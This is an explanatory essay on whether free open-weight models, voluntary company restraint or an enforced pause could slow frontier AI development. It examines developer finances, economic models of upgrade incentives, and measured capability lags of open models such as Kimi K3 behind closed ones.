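# Slowing AI development: open-weight competition, voluntary restraint and an enforced pause

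## The three routes and what "slower" means

People who propose slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) want to hold back the most capable systems, usually to gain time. Some want that time for research on keeping very capable systems under human control, while others worry more about misuse, jobs or political power. They also disagree about how to do it. Some people argue that models anyone can download already slow the most advanced work, because they cut the profits that would pay for the next model. Others want companies to hold back voluntarily, or governments to impose a halt by law or treaty.

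### How developers build, fund and sell a model

The models discussed here are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer repeatedly feeds it text and other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time.

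Training needs compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. An older study of 45 frontier models by Epoch AI, the research group whose data Poleg uses, found that costs grew faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year, counting hardware depreciation and energy.

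Final training runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of this spending, respectively.

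If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who can learn that from the leader may match the result for a fraction of the cost. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. One form is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with the model for this purpose. Denain and Wu expect followers to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs, since they can skip experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

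The sums involved are far larger than the cost of any single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI also puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That commitment equals around thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company's cash, short-term investments and credit line came to about a sixth of it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out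 that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

So funding for frontier development depends largely on what investors and lenders expect a company to earn later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the same point about the largest developers generally, whose building plans go well beyond what their current profits could fund. Anything that lowers expected revenue could therefore, in principle, slow the next round of building. The pressure visible so far is modest. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, by Nolan's account, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

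Anthropic and OpenAI earn that revenue by selling access to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Customers pay by subscription or by the token, which is a short piece of text. The developer keeps the weights, sets the price, and can change the model or cut a customer off.

### What publishing the weights changes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some developers also publish their training data and code, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves "open-source" for models released this way. The distinction matters little for the speed of AI development, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

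After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can stop offering it for download, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, see what their owners do with them, or keep its guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) in place. Freedom from the developer's control has legitimate uses. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, the guardrails on the closed models it tried first blocked much of the analysis. Its staff switched to a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Brookings. An intruder could have used the same model. A developer therefore has to exercise control before it releases an open model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers share no standard for deciding when or how to release one. The paper proposes tiers of openness that depend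 on a risk assessment.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter it fills 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip. Chizhik (2026) explains in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that running a model of that size takes a cluster of chips with fast links between them and a team that knows how to manage it. A company, a university or a government can rent such a cluster, but someone with a laptop has to use smaller open models.

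Publication also changes the price. Unless the licence requires a fee, a cloud company that hosts an open model has no development costs to recover, so rival hosts can bid the price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity. The developer then competes with sellers of its own product, and has to earn its money from hosting, adapting the model to particular customers or building services on top of it. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. This implies that closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of work, though part of the gap is probably because they do harder tasks. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, cites research in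 which switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025, which implies that closed prices were a little more than three times as high.

### The three routes

The open-weight route means slowing frontier development by letting free models reduce the return on building better ones. Kimi K3 is a current example. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* describes it as edging closer to the best American models while costing less, and frontier developers lose revenue when customers switch to it. If the effect is real, Moonshot AI could cause this slowdown without intending to, simply by publishing the model for its own commercial reasons. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist".

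Voluntary restraint relies on company promises, professional norms and public pressure, with no legal penalty for a company that doesn't slow down. For example, Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, made a month after public calls for a slowdown, discusses "Pacing the Frontier", where pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does, so the rest of the promise binds nobody until the others join.

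An enforced pause, or moratorium, is a halt or ceiling on frontier development, backed by law or treaty, with penalties for violations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving public access to current, safe applications.

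### Capability restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) offers a more general way to compare such proposals. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says safe development depends on three things: safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it). He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

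Capability restraint in this sense is an ability that a society could have without using. Carlsmith speaks of "building the brakes", and voluntary restraint and an enforced pause are both attempts to do this, weak or strong. The open-weight route fits the idea badly because, although it might slow the frontier, it gives nobody a way to slow it further when a danger appears or to ease off when the danger has passed.

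Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several together. A company ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by using the time to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race, but the others will continue without it. Collective restraint avoids both limits but needs a regulator, an agreement or some other means of making the slowdown mutual. It also needs a way to restart development. Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". He thinks a regime that could only red-light would be harder to get adopted.

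Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years looks feasible for a large coalition of countries, and that decades look much harder. Governments can find large data centres more easily than they can find research on algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders pause, a rogue developer with a tenth of their compute needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings to draw level, which takes a little over two years. With a hundredth of their compute, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. The estimate's margin of error is five to fourteen months per halving, so the first figure could be anywhere from under a year and a half to almost four years. Algorithmic progress might also slow in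 a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

### Four meanings of "slower"

People who argue about slowing AI often have different quantities in mind:

- frontier capability, or how fast the best models in existence improve;
- investment, or how fast spending on chips, data centres and research grows;
- adoption, or how fast businesses, governments and households put AI to use;
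- time for safety work, or how long researchers have to study and secure systems at one level of capability before the next arrives.

The first two are different, though they are easy to confuse because compute has driven so much of the progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, at a time when capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Cheap open models could therefore deprive frontier developers of revenue while other companies buy more chips to run the open models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the whole market, where usage is growing faster than the cost of compute is falling, so total spending keeps rising.

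Open models can speed up adoption even if they slow the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a critic of AI prices who says that some open models are as good "without the price tag", and a business that balks at a closed model's price may well use a free one. Microsoft (2026), an industry letter in favor of spreading AI into every sector of the American economy, argues for open weights partly because they help adoption. According to Chizhik, Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, similarly told Ball that open models slow AI only if speed is measured by model development and not by use. Chilson and Ball can both be right, since they are measuring different things. But someone who fears mass unemployment should find little comfort in a policy that slows the frontier and speeds adoption.

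Time for safety work is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. The capability lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months and treats it as warning time, because if the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, people will have had half a year with comparable systems to prepare. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months for skill at cyberattack and defence. A shorter lag would put more pressure on the leaders' prices, which the open-weight route needs in order to slow investment, but it would also leave defenders less time to prepare.

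An enforced pause can also add time at the wrong stage of AI development. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause does not maximise the time spent in the critical ranges of capability, and prefers adjustable limits on research compute and a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. The tax would slow adoption, which the draft by Scher and colleagues tries to avoid.

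What researchers may do during the pause also matters. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That work needs capable models and a good deal of compute, so a total ban would stop it too. Some advocates of a pause prefer raising human intelligence by biological means, but Carlsmith thinks that would probably take more than a decade.

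Carlsmith also roughly estimates when delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet that threshold. The calculation assumes that waiting lowers the risk at all, which depends on the safety work done in that time.

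### Three tests

The first test for any of these routes is whether anyone can detect a party that does not comply and make it stop. The open-weight route partly avoids this problem because it requires nothing of frontier developers, but nobody can compel Moonshot AI or its successors to keep publishing their weights.

The second test is how each route affects the distribution of power. Brookings warns of a few closed developers holding too much power. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate AI development in one project or under one dominant state. Slowing frontier development does not by itself resolve either concern.

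The last test is what would have to be true for a route to succeed, and one route can undermine the conditions another needs. *The Closing Window* lists the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If a government relied on open weights to slow the frontier this year and one of those models proved dangerous, it might no longer be able to enforce an effective pause.

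## Economic models of how free weights affect investment

Open-weight competition can slow AI development only if frontier developers and their funders decide to spend less. Free models take revenue from closed ones, but that alone does not make the next closed model a bad investment. When deciding whether to build it, a developer compares its expected earnings with and without the new model, and a free rival can lower both figures by the same amount.

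### When an upgrade pays

In May 2024 a contributor to an online forum posted a short mathematical model of this decision to answer the claim that open models speed up the race between developers. Let f(x) be the value, in dollars per day, that a customer gets from an AI model that cost x to train. The best free model cost x to train, and one developer sells a closed model that cost a larger amount, y. Customers can use the free model instead, so they will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the closed one. If n identical customers pay that price for m days, the developer's revenue is nm(f(y) − f(x)).

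A better free model reduces this revenue, so a company with nothing on the market has less reason to enter. Now suppose a developer already sells y and is considering an upgrade, z. The upgrade would bring in nm(f(z) − f(x)). Subtracting what y already earns leaves a gain of nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on the free model.

The free model's value matters again if that model improves enough. Suppose the free model is worth $2 a day to each customer, the current closed model $3 and the possible upgrade $3.50. The table shows the developer's revenue per customer over 365 days if the free model stays the same, or if a better one replaces it after day 90.

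| Value of the free model after day 90 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 (no change) | $365.00 | $547.50 | $182.50 |
| $2.90 | $117.50 | $300.00 | $182.50 |
| $3.20 | $90.00 | $217.50 | $127.50 |
| $3.50 | $90.00 | $135.00 | $45.00 |

If the upgrade costs $150 per customer to build, it is worth building in the first two cases but not in the last two. A free model worth $2.90 lowers the price of both closed models by 90 cents a day, so the gap between them stays the same. Once the free model is worth more than $3, the current closed model earns nothing, and further improvements in the free model reduce only the upgrade's revenue. In this economic model, the incentive to upgrade therefore falls only if the free model overtakes the developer's current one, and even that may not be enough to stop the upgrade. With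 these numbers, the free model has to reach about $3.12 by day 90 to stop it, and a free model worth $3.20 has to arrive before about day 203.

Training costs the same however many people use the model, so the cost per customer also falls as the number of customers grows. If that number doubles, the $150 becomes $75 and the upgrade pays again at $3.20. Market growth has made up for much of the revenue that frontier models lose to newer ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. But the market's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median frontier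 model still on sale a year later was earning only 8% less in dollars. OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI companies, and if it had grown only as fast as they did, the fall would have been 67 to 78%.

### Copying, running costs and switching costs

In the forum model, the free model's progress doesn't depend on what the developer does. But if followers learn from the leader, building the upgrade also improves the free model. Suppose the free model has already caught up with the current closed one, so that both are worth $3, and that followers need six months to match anything new. The $3.50 upgrade then earns 50 cents a day for half a year, or about $91 per customer, and nothing afterwards. If it costs $150, it loses money, because it would need about 300 days of exclusive sales to break even.

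This version is much more favourable to the open-weight route than the original, because the free model only has to follow the frontier quickly rather than get ahead of it by itself. Dean Ball of OpenAI described the same time pressure in a June 2026 essay that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Ball says developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors arrive and "margins compress".

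Free weights still cost money to run. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest running costs for work of frontier quality. Kimi K3 costs less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but reportedly uses many more tokens per task. Suppose a free model worth $3.20 a day costs 90 cents a day to run, and a closed model worth $3 costs 50 cents. The value that matters for the upgrade is what remains after running costs, which is $2.30 for the free model and $2.50 for the closed one, so the free model has not overtaken the closed one.

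Customers who switch models also have to spend staff time and rebuild software. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* describes how AI developers try to use these switching costs to keep business customers, imitating enterprise software companies, which have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Switching costs let a closed developer charge more before its customers leave, so a free model's advantage has to be at least as large as those costs to win them over.

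The weakest assumption is probably that only one company sells closed models. Two developers with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, even without a free model. The forum post answers that models specialise, so each developer has something like a monopoly in its own niche. That is hard to reconcile with the market for coding models, where several companies sell to the same customers.

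### Margins and access to capital

In a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, Ball calls open-weight models decelerationist because they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like chips and data centres. As Chizhik explains the reasoning, nobody will put billions into a training run if a free model soon matches the result. OpenAI would lose from the competition Ball describes, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

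Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, has no such interest and agrees with Ball on this point. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, also from July 2026, he writes that lower margins leave closed developers with less profit to put into future models and make it harder for them to raise money, because investors expect the companies to eventually be worth less. Lambert expects both effects to slow the most transformative AI and considers this good for society, since it allows more time to deal with new capabilities.

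The forum model leaves this out because it assumes that a developer can always pay for an upgrade that is worth building. The second row of the table shows how that assumption can fail. The free model has risen to $2.90, and the upgrade is still worth building because it adds $182.50 per customer and costs $150. But if the developer already owes $200 per customer for data centres and past training, it takes in $300 with the upgrade, pays the earlier creditors $200, and has only $100 left for whoever lent it the $150. A new lender who ranks behind the earlier ones will refuse. If the free model had stayed at $2, the developer would have had $347.50 left and could have borrowed easily. Economists call this problem debt overhang. Free models could therefore stop an upgrade without overtaking anything, by reducing the revenue that supports old commitments.

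How much this matters depends on who is at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on outside money, and received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Google and Meta can pay for training out of their other businesses. A loss of outside investment might therefore move frontier work to the richest companies before it slowed the work. Lambert doubts that the two effects are strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from joining the world's most valuable companies. Neither Lambert nor Ball estimates how much investment would be lost.

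Thompson disputes the premise. He thinks frontier developers charge high prices now because compute is scarce and because they are used to needing each model's sales to pay for the next training run. He expects revenue from running models to grow much faster than training costs, so developers can accept lower prices and make up the difference in volume. If that is right, a free model can cut margins sharply and still leave developers enough money to train the next model.

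### Commoditisation and the Linux comparison

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the technology policy writer Kristian Stout (2026) answers Ball directly. Stout accepts that parts of the market are becoming commodities, with buyers choosing mainly on price, but denies that this has to deter investment. Stout's example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Android and much of the cloud industry run on it. Companies stopped trying to profit from the operating system and instead earned their money from data, distribution and applications.

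Linux is good evidence that an industry can keep investing when one of its layers becomes free. It's weaker evidence about how fast frontier AI would advance, because the AI investment at issue is in the layer that would become free. Training a model also costs far more, relative to everything else, than writing an operating system. Artzi makes this point in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* and asks where the money for open models would come from. Linux users can also improve its code directly, while people who adapt an open model help its developer mostly indirectly, through the data and techniques they produce.

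Several economists agree with Stout that the money will move elsewhere, but their views on AI developers are closer to Ball's. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe AI developers as squeezed between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who are monopolists. They expect the profits to go to the companies above and below the developers in the supply chain. Catalini, an economist at MIT, argues that open weights redirect AI investment, changing who builds and what they build, rather than undermining it. Spending on frontier training could fall even if both arguments are right.

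Thompson's arithmetic for commodity markets suggests that only developers with low running costs could keep funding new models in such a market. In the example, three suppliers can each make 10 units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and customers want 25 units at a price of $20. All three sell at $20. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $100, the second $50 and the third nothing, so the third cannot recover what it spent on research and may go bankrupt.

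Stout also argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that free models will eliminate the investment it needs. But both can be true if followers copy quickly. In the copying example, the upgrade is worth an extra 50 cents a day to each customer, or $182.50 in the first year, and the developer collects only $91 of that. Patents and copyright exist because inventors in many industries face this gap between what an invention is worth and what they can charge for it.

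Bond prices are weak evidence that investors see open and closed AI progress differently. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term bond markets move in opposite directions after open and closed releases. One possible reason is that open models let more kinds of companies invest in AI, which would raise demand for resources now. Another is that traders expect open models to bring higher growth, or a higher risk of human extinction. The price movements don't show which of these explanations apply.

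### Competition can make leaders invest more

Price pressure sometimes makes a company innovate more, because innovating can relieve that pressure. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, explain when this happens. Like the forum model, their theory compares profits after an innovation with profits before it. Competition encourages innovation when two firms are level, because it has already cut both firms' profits and each has a lot to gain by getting ahead. It discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because that firm makes little money anyway and competition mostly reduces what it would earn by catching up. As competition intensifies, more industries end up with a leader and a laggard, and the discouraging effect starts to outweigh the encouraging one.

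Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British companies in seventeen industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low an industry's profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition until margins fell to about 5% of sales and then declined, forming an inverted U. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they repeated the analysis using shifts in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and competition rulings, and found the same shape. A later laboratory experiment, *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, likewise found that more competition raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it for those that were behind.

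A small change to the forum model produces the same reaction. Suppose customers cannot afford more than $2.80 a day. Without a free alternative, the developer charges $2.80 for its current model and could charge no more for an upgrade, so it has no reason to build one. A free model worth $2 a day forces the price of the current model down to $1, but the upgrade would sell for $1.50, so building it would bring in an extra 50 cents a day per customer.

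In frontier AI, the leading developers are close together and weaker ones are behind. The British results suggest that free models would spur the leaders and drive out the weaker closed developers, leaving fewer companies at the frontier without necessarily slowing progress. The comparison is loose because most of those patents must have cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs, and the firms' competitors had to charge for their products. An AI developer's profit margin also doesn't show where it sits on the curve, since a company that spends heavily on its next model may report a loss even while charging far more than its running costs.

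A reply to the forum post describes a similar pattern in a developer that cares about safety as well as profit. If the developer has no free competition, it can hold back. If free open-weight models are close behind, it pushes capabilities as fast as it can to keep its customers, which leaves no room for voluntary restraint. If the free models catch up, it goes bankrupt.

### People who would pay anyway

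All these arguments assume that spending responds to expected profit. People who start companies tend to be unusually confident of success, and another reply to the forum post argues that poor prospects would take a long time to affect their decisions. Until then, free competition would only make them hurry. Investors can be slow to react too. Catalini cites an estimate that American railways in 1890 earned their owners 3.5% a year, while the return to society as a whole was 48%. The panic of 1893 pushed more than a hundred railway companies into receivership, but they had already laid the track. Low returns did eventually affect the railways, but a similar correction in AI may come too late for someone who wants development to slow within a few years.

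Other funders, such as a government that wants an advantage over a rival state, may pay for training regardless of the commercial return. Free weights help such a government's researchers catch up. Ball predicts that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end with the state providing AI. If so, free weights might replace private money with public money in frontier development, which would slow only if governments spent less than investors had.

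Sellers of chips and cloud services can also gain from free models, because customers need hardware whichever model they run. Making one product cheap to increase demand for another is known as commoditising a complement. Microsoft organised the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later, which is weak evidence against the view that free models are only a threat to it. Thompson thinks China's government has a similar motive to the chip and cloud sellers, since Chinese industry leads in areas such as robotics and would benefit from cheap AI.

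Chip and cloud companies have a good reason to fund free models but less reason to fund the most capable model in the world, because a free model a few months behind the frontier can generate enough demand to fill a data centre. If they fund only free models that trail the frontier, they increase the pressure on closed developers without replacing them.

### Why developers publish weights

The open-weight route also needs a steady supply of strong free models from companies that could have charged for them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate what those companies get in return. Their data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba (Qwen) from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely others could adapt and run it. They measured adoption by the number of outside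 developers who built on each model each month. They then assumed that each company makes its models more open until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit, and used that assumption to work out what the benefits must be.

The researchers estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. The rest of the return comes later. Outside developers who adapt a model produce data, techniques and fault reports, which its owner can use to build a better successor that attracts more developers. Only Qwen's short-run benefit was statistically distinguishable from zero.

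They also find that openness attracts fewer additional users as models improve. On their quality scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the estimated effect reaches zero at about 0.43 and is negative above that. The median model in their adoption data scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. A likely reason is that the strongest models need hardware that most users don't have, so those users benefit less from downloadable weights. Models in the data were also less open the closer they were to the frontier. This is a problem for the open-weight route, which depends on companies publishing the models they have most reason to keep closed.

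The estimates are fragile, however. To calculate the costs of openness, Jamison and Yu assume a short-run benefit of 2.5 units per adopter, but in the next step they estimate that benefit at 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure until the two figures agree is numerically unstable. They also leave out competition with closed models, the kind that matters most here. Their finding that companies publish weights mainly for later rewards seems plausible, but I would not rely much on the exact proportions.

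Moonshot AI may have a more immediate reason to publish its weights, which is a shortage of compute. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware, while Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access. This motive would weaken if Moonshot got enough chips. Companies do change their minds about openness, as Alibaba did when it stopped publishing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026 and then announced in July that it would publish those of Qwen3.8 Max.

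### Rules that reward openness

A government could try to maintain the supply of open models by making closed ones more expensive to offer. The European Union's AI Act already exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a general rule of this kind. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for models that fall short, and the developer decides how open to be. In their analysis, the developer earns a share of the revenue from a closed model's use but gains only a better reputation from an open one, although outside specialists can improve an open model more cheaply.

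The better the original model is, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed, and under their formulas the penalty needed to change that preference can grow quickly. Suppose a closed developer keeps half of the revenue and spends a tenth of it on running the model, while a fully open developer gets a reputational benefit equal to nine tenths of the revenue. If the model's starting performance is 1, a penalty of about 0.1 is enough to make full openness better for the developer than almost complete closure. If it is 2, the penalty has to be about 0.6. Developers would therefore tend to open weaker models under a flat penalty and keep the strongest ones closed.

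Subsidies could also backfire for anyone hoping to slow the frontier, by giving developers more money to invest. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a developer that sets its fee and its openness, a company that adapts the model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. They find that a small subsidy for using the models can benefit the two developers, the company and its customers, which makes it attractive as industrial policy. They also warn that developers respond to such policies by changing their prices and their openness.

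### When free weights would slow the frontier

For free weights to slow frontier development, followers have to match new closed models before those models have earned back their cost, even after customers account for the expense of switching to a free model and running it. The number of paying customers must also grow too slowly to make up for the lost margin. If followers are slower than that, free weights can still slow development by affecting developers' financing, but only where frontier developers depend on outside investors and have large financial commitments.

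Free weights can slow the frontier by discouraging closed developers only if nobody else is willing to fund the same work, including governments, chip makers, companies with large profits from other products, and the developers of free models. If a free model overtakes the closed ones and keeps improving at the same rate, closed developers may well give up, but the frontier will not have slowed, and the leading model will be free to download.

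The route therefore works best when followers copy quickly but are bad at advancing the frontier themselves. Artzi notes that, if claims about distillation are true, open models rely largely on training that closed developers paid for. Such followers have less to copy when the leader waits, so they cannot advance the frontier in its place, and the leader can wait until the next upgrade would cover its cost. In the copying example, the upgrade costs $150 per customer and would earn $91. If the compute needed for it halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate for algorithmic progress generally, the cost falls to $91 in a little under six months, and the developer then builds it.

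## Market and capability data since strong open models appeared

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 has been the best test so far of whether free models slow frontier development. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model up to that time. Since then, frontier models have kept improving and most funding has continued. A sharp slowdown would probably be visible by now, but a small one could easily be missed in the figures.

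### The Kimi K3 release

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and began selling access the same day. In its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and conceded that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were still better overall. In the outside rankings listed in Lambert's Interconnects essay, K3 was second on the Vals AI index, third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first for building web pages.

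Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or little more than half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit numbers. The company still recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The Decoder, an AI news site, compares this with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, cost $0.95 and $4, and K3 costs the same as Anthropic's weaker Sonnet 5. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said K3 was not the bargain people expect from Chinese developers.

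When K3's weights came out, seven companies were already selling the model through the OpenRouter marketplace. Willison found that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did, so competition between hosts had not yet lowered the price. The licence may be part of the reason. It requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Such agreements could let Moonshot recover some of its training costs from other hosts, which would help it pay for the next open model but would also reduce the pressure on closed developers to cut prices.

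### How far behind open models are

To measure the capability lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests and check how much earlier a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting back from the day the open model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public on 27 July, which dates the matching closed score to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, was 130 days behind at its release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024.

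In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that recent open models matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models attempt a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall for lack of long-term planning rather than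 hacking skill.

AISI also warned that its result might not hold for the closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. K3's results supported this warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and found that the lag was still six to seven months in October.

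Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models in general capability at three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source and date | Subject | Open model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
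| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | Average of the best | 3 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch, April 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
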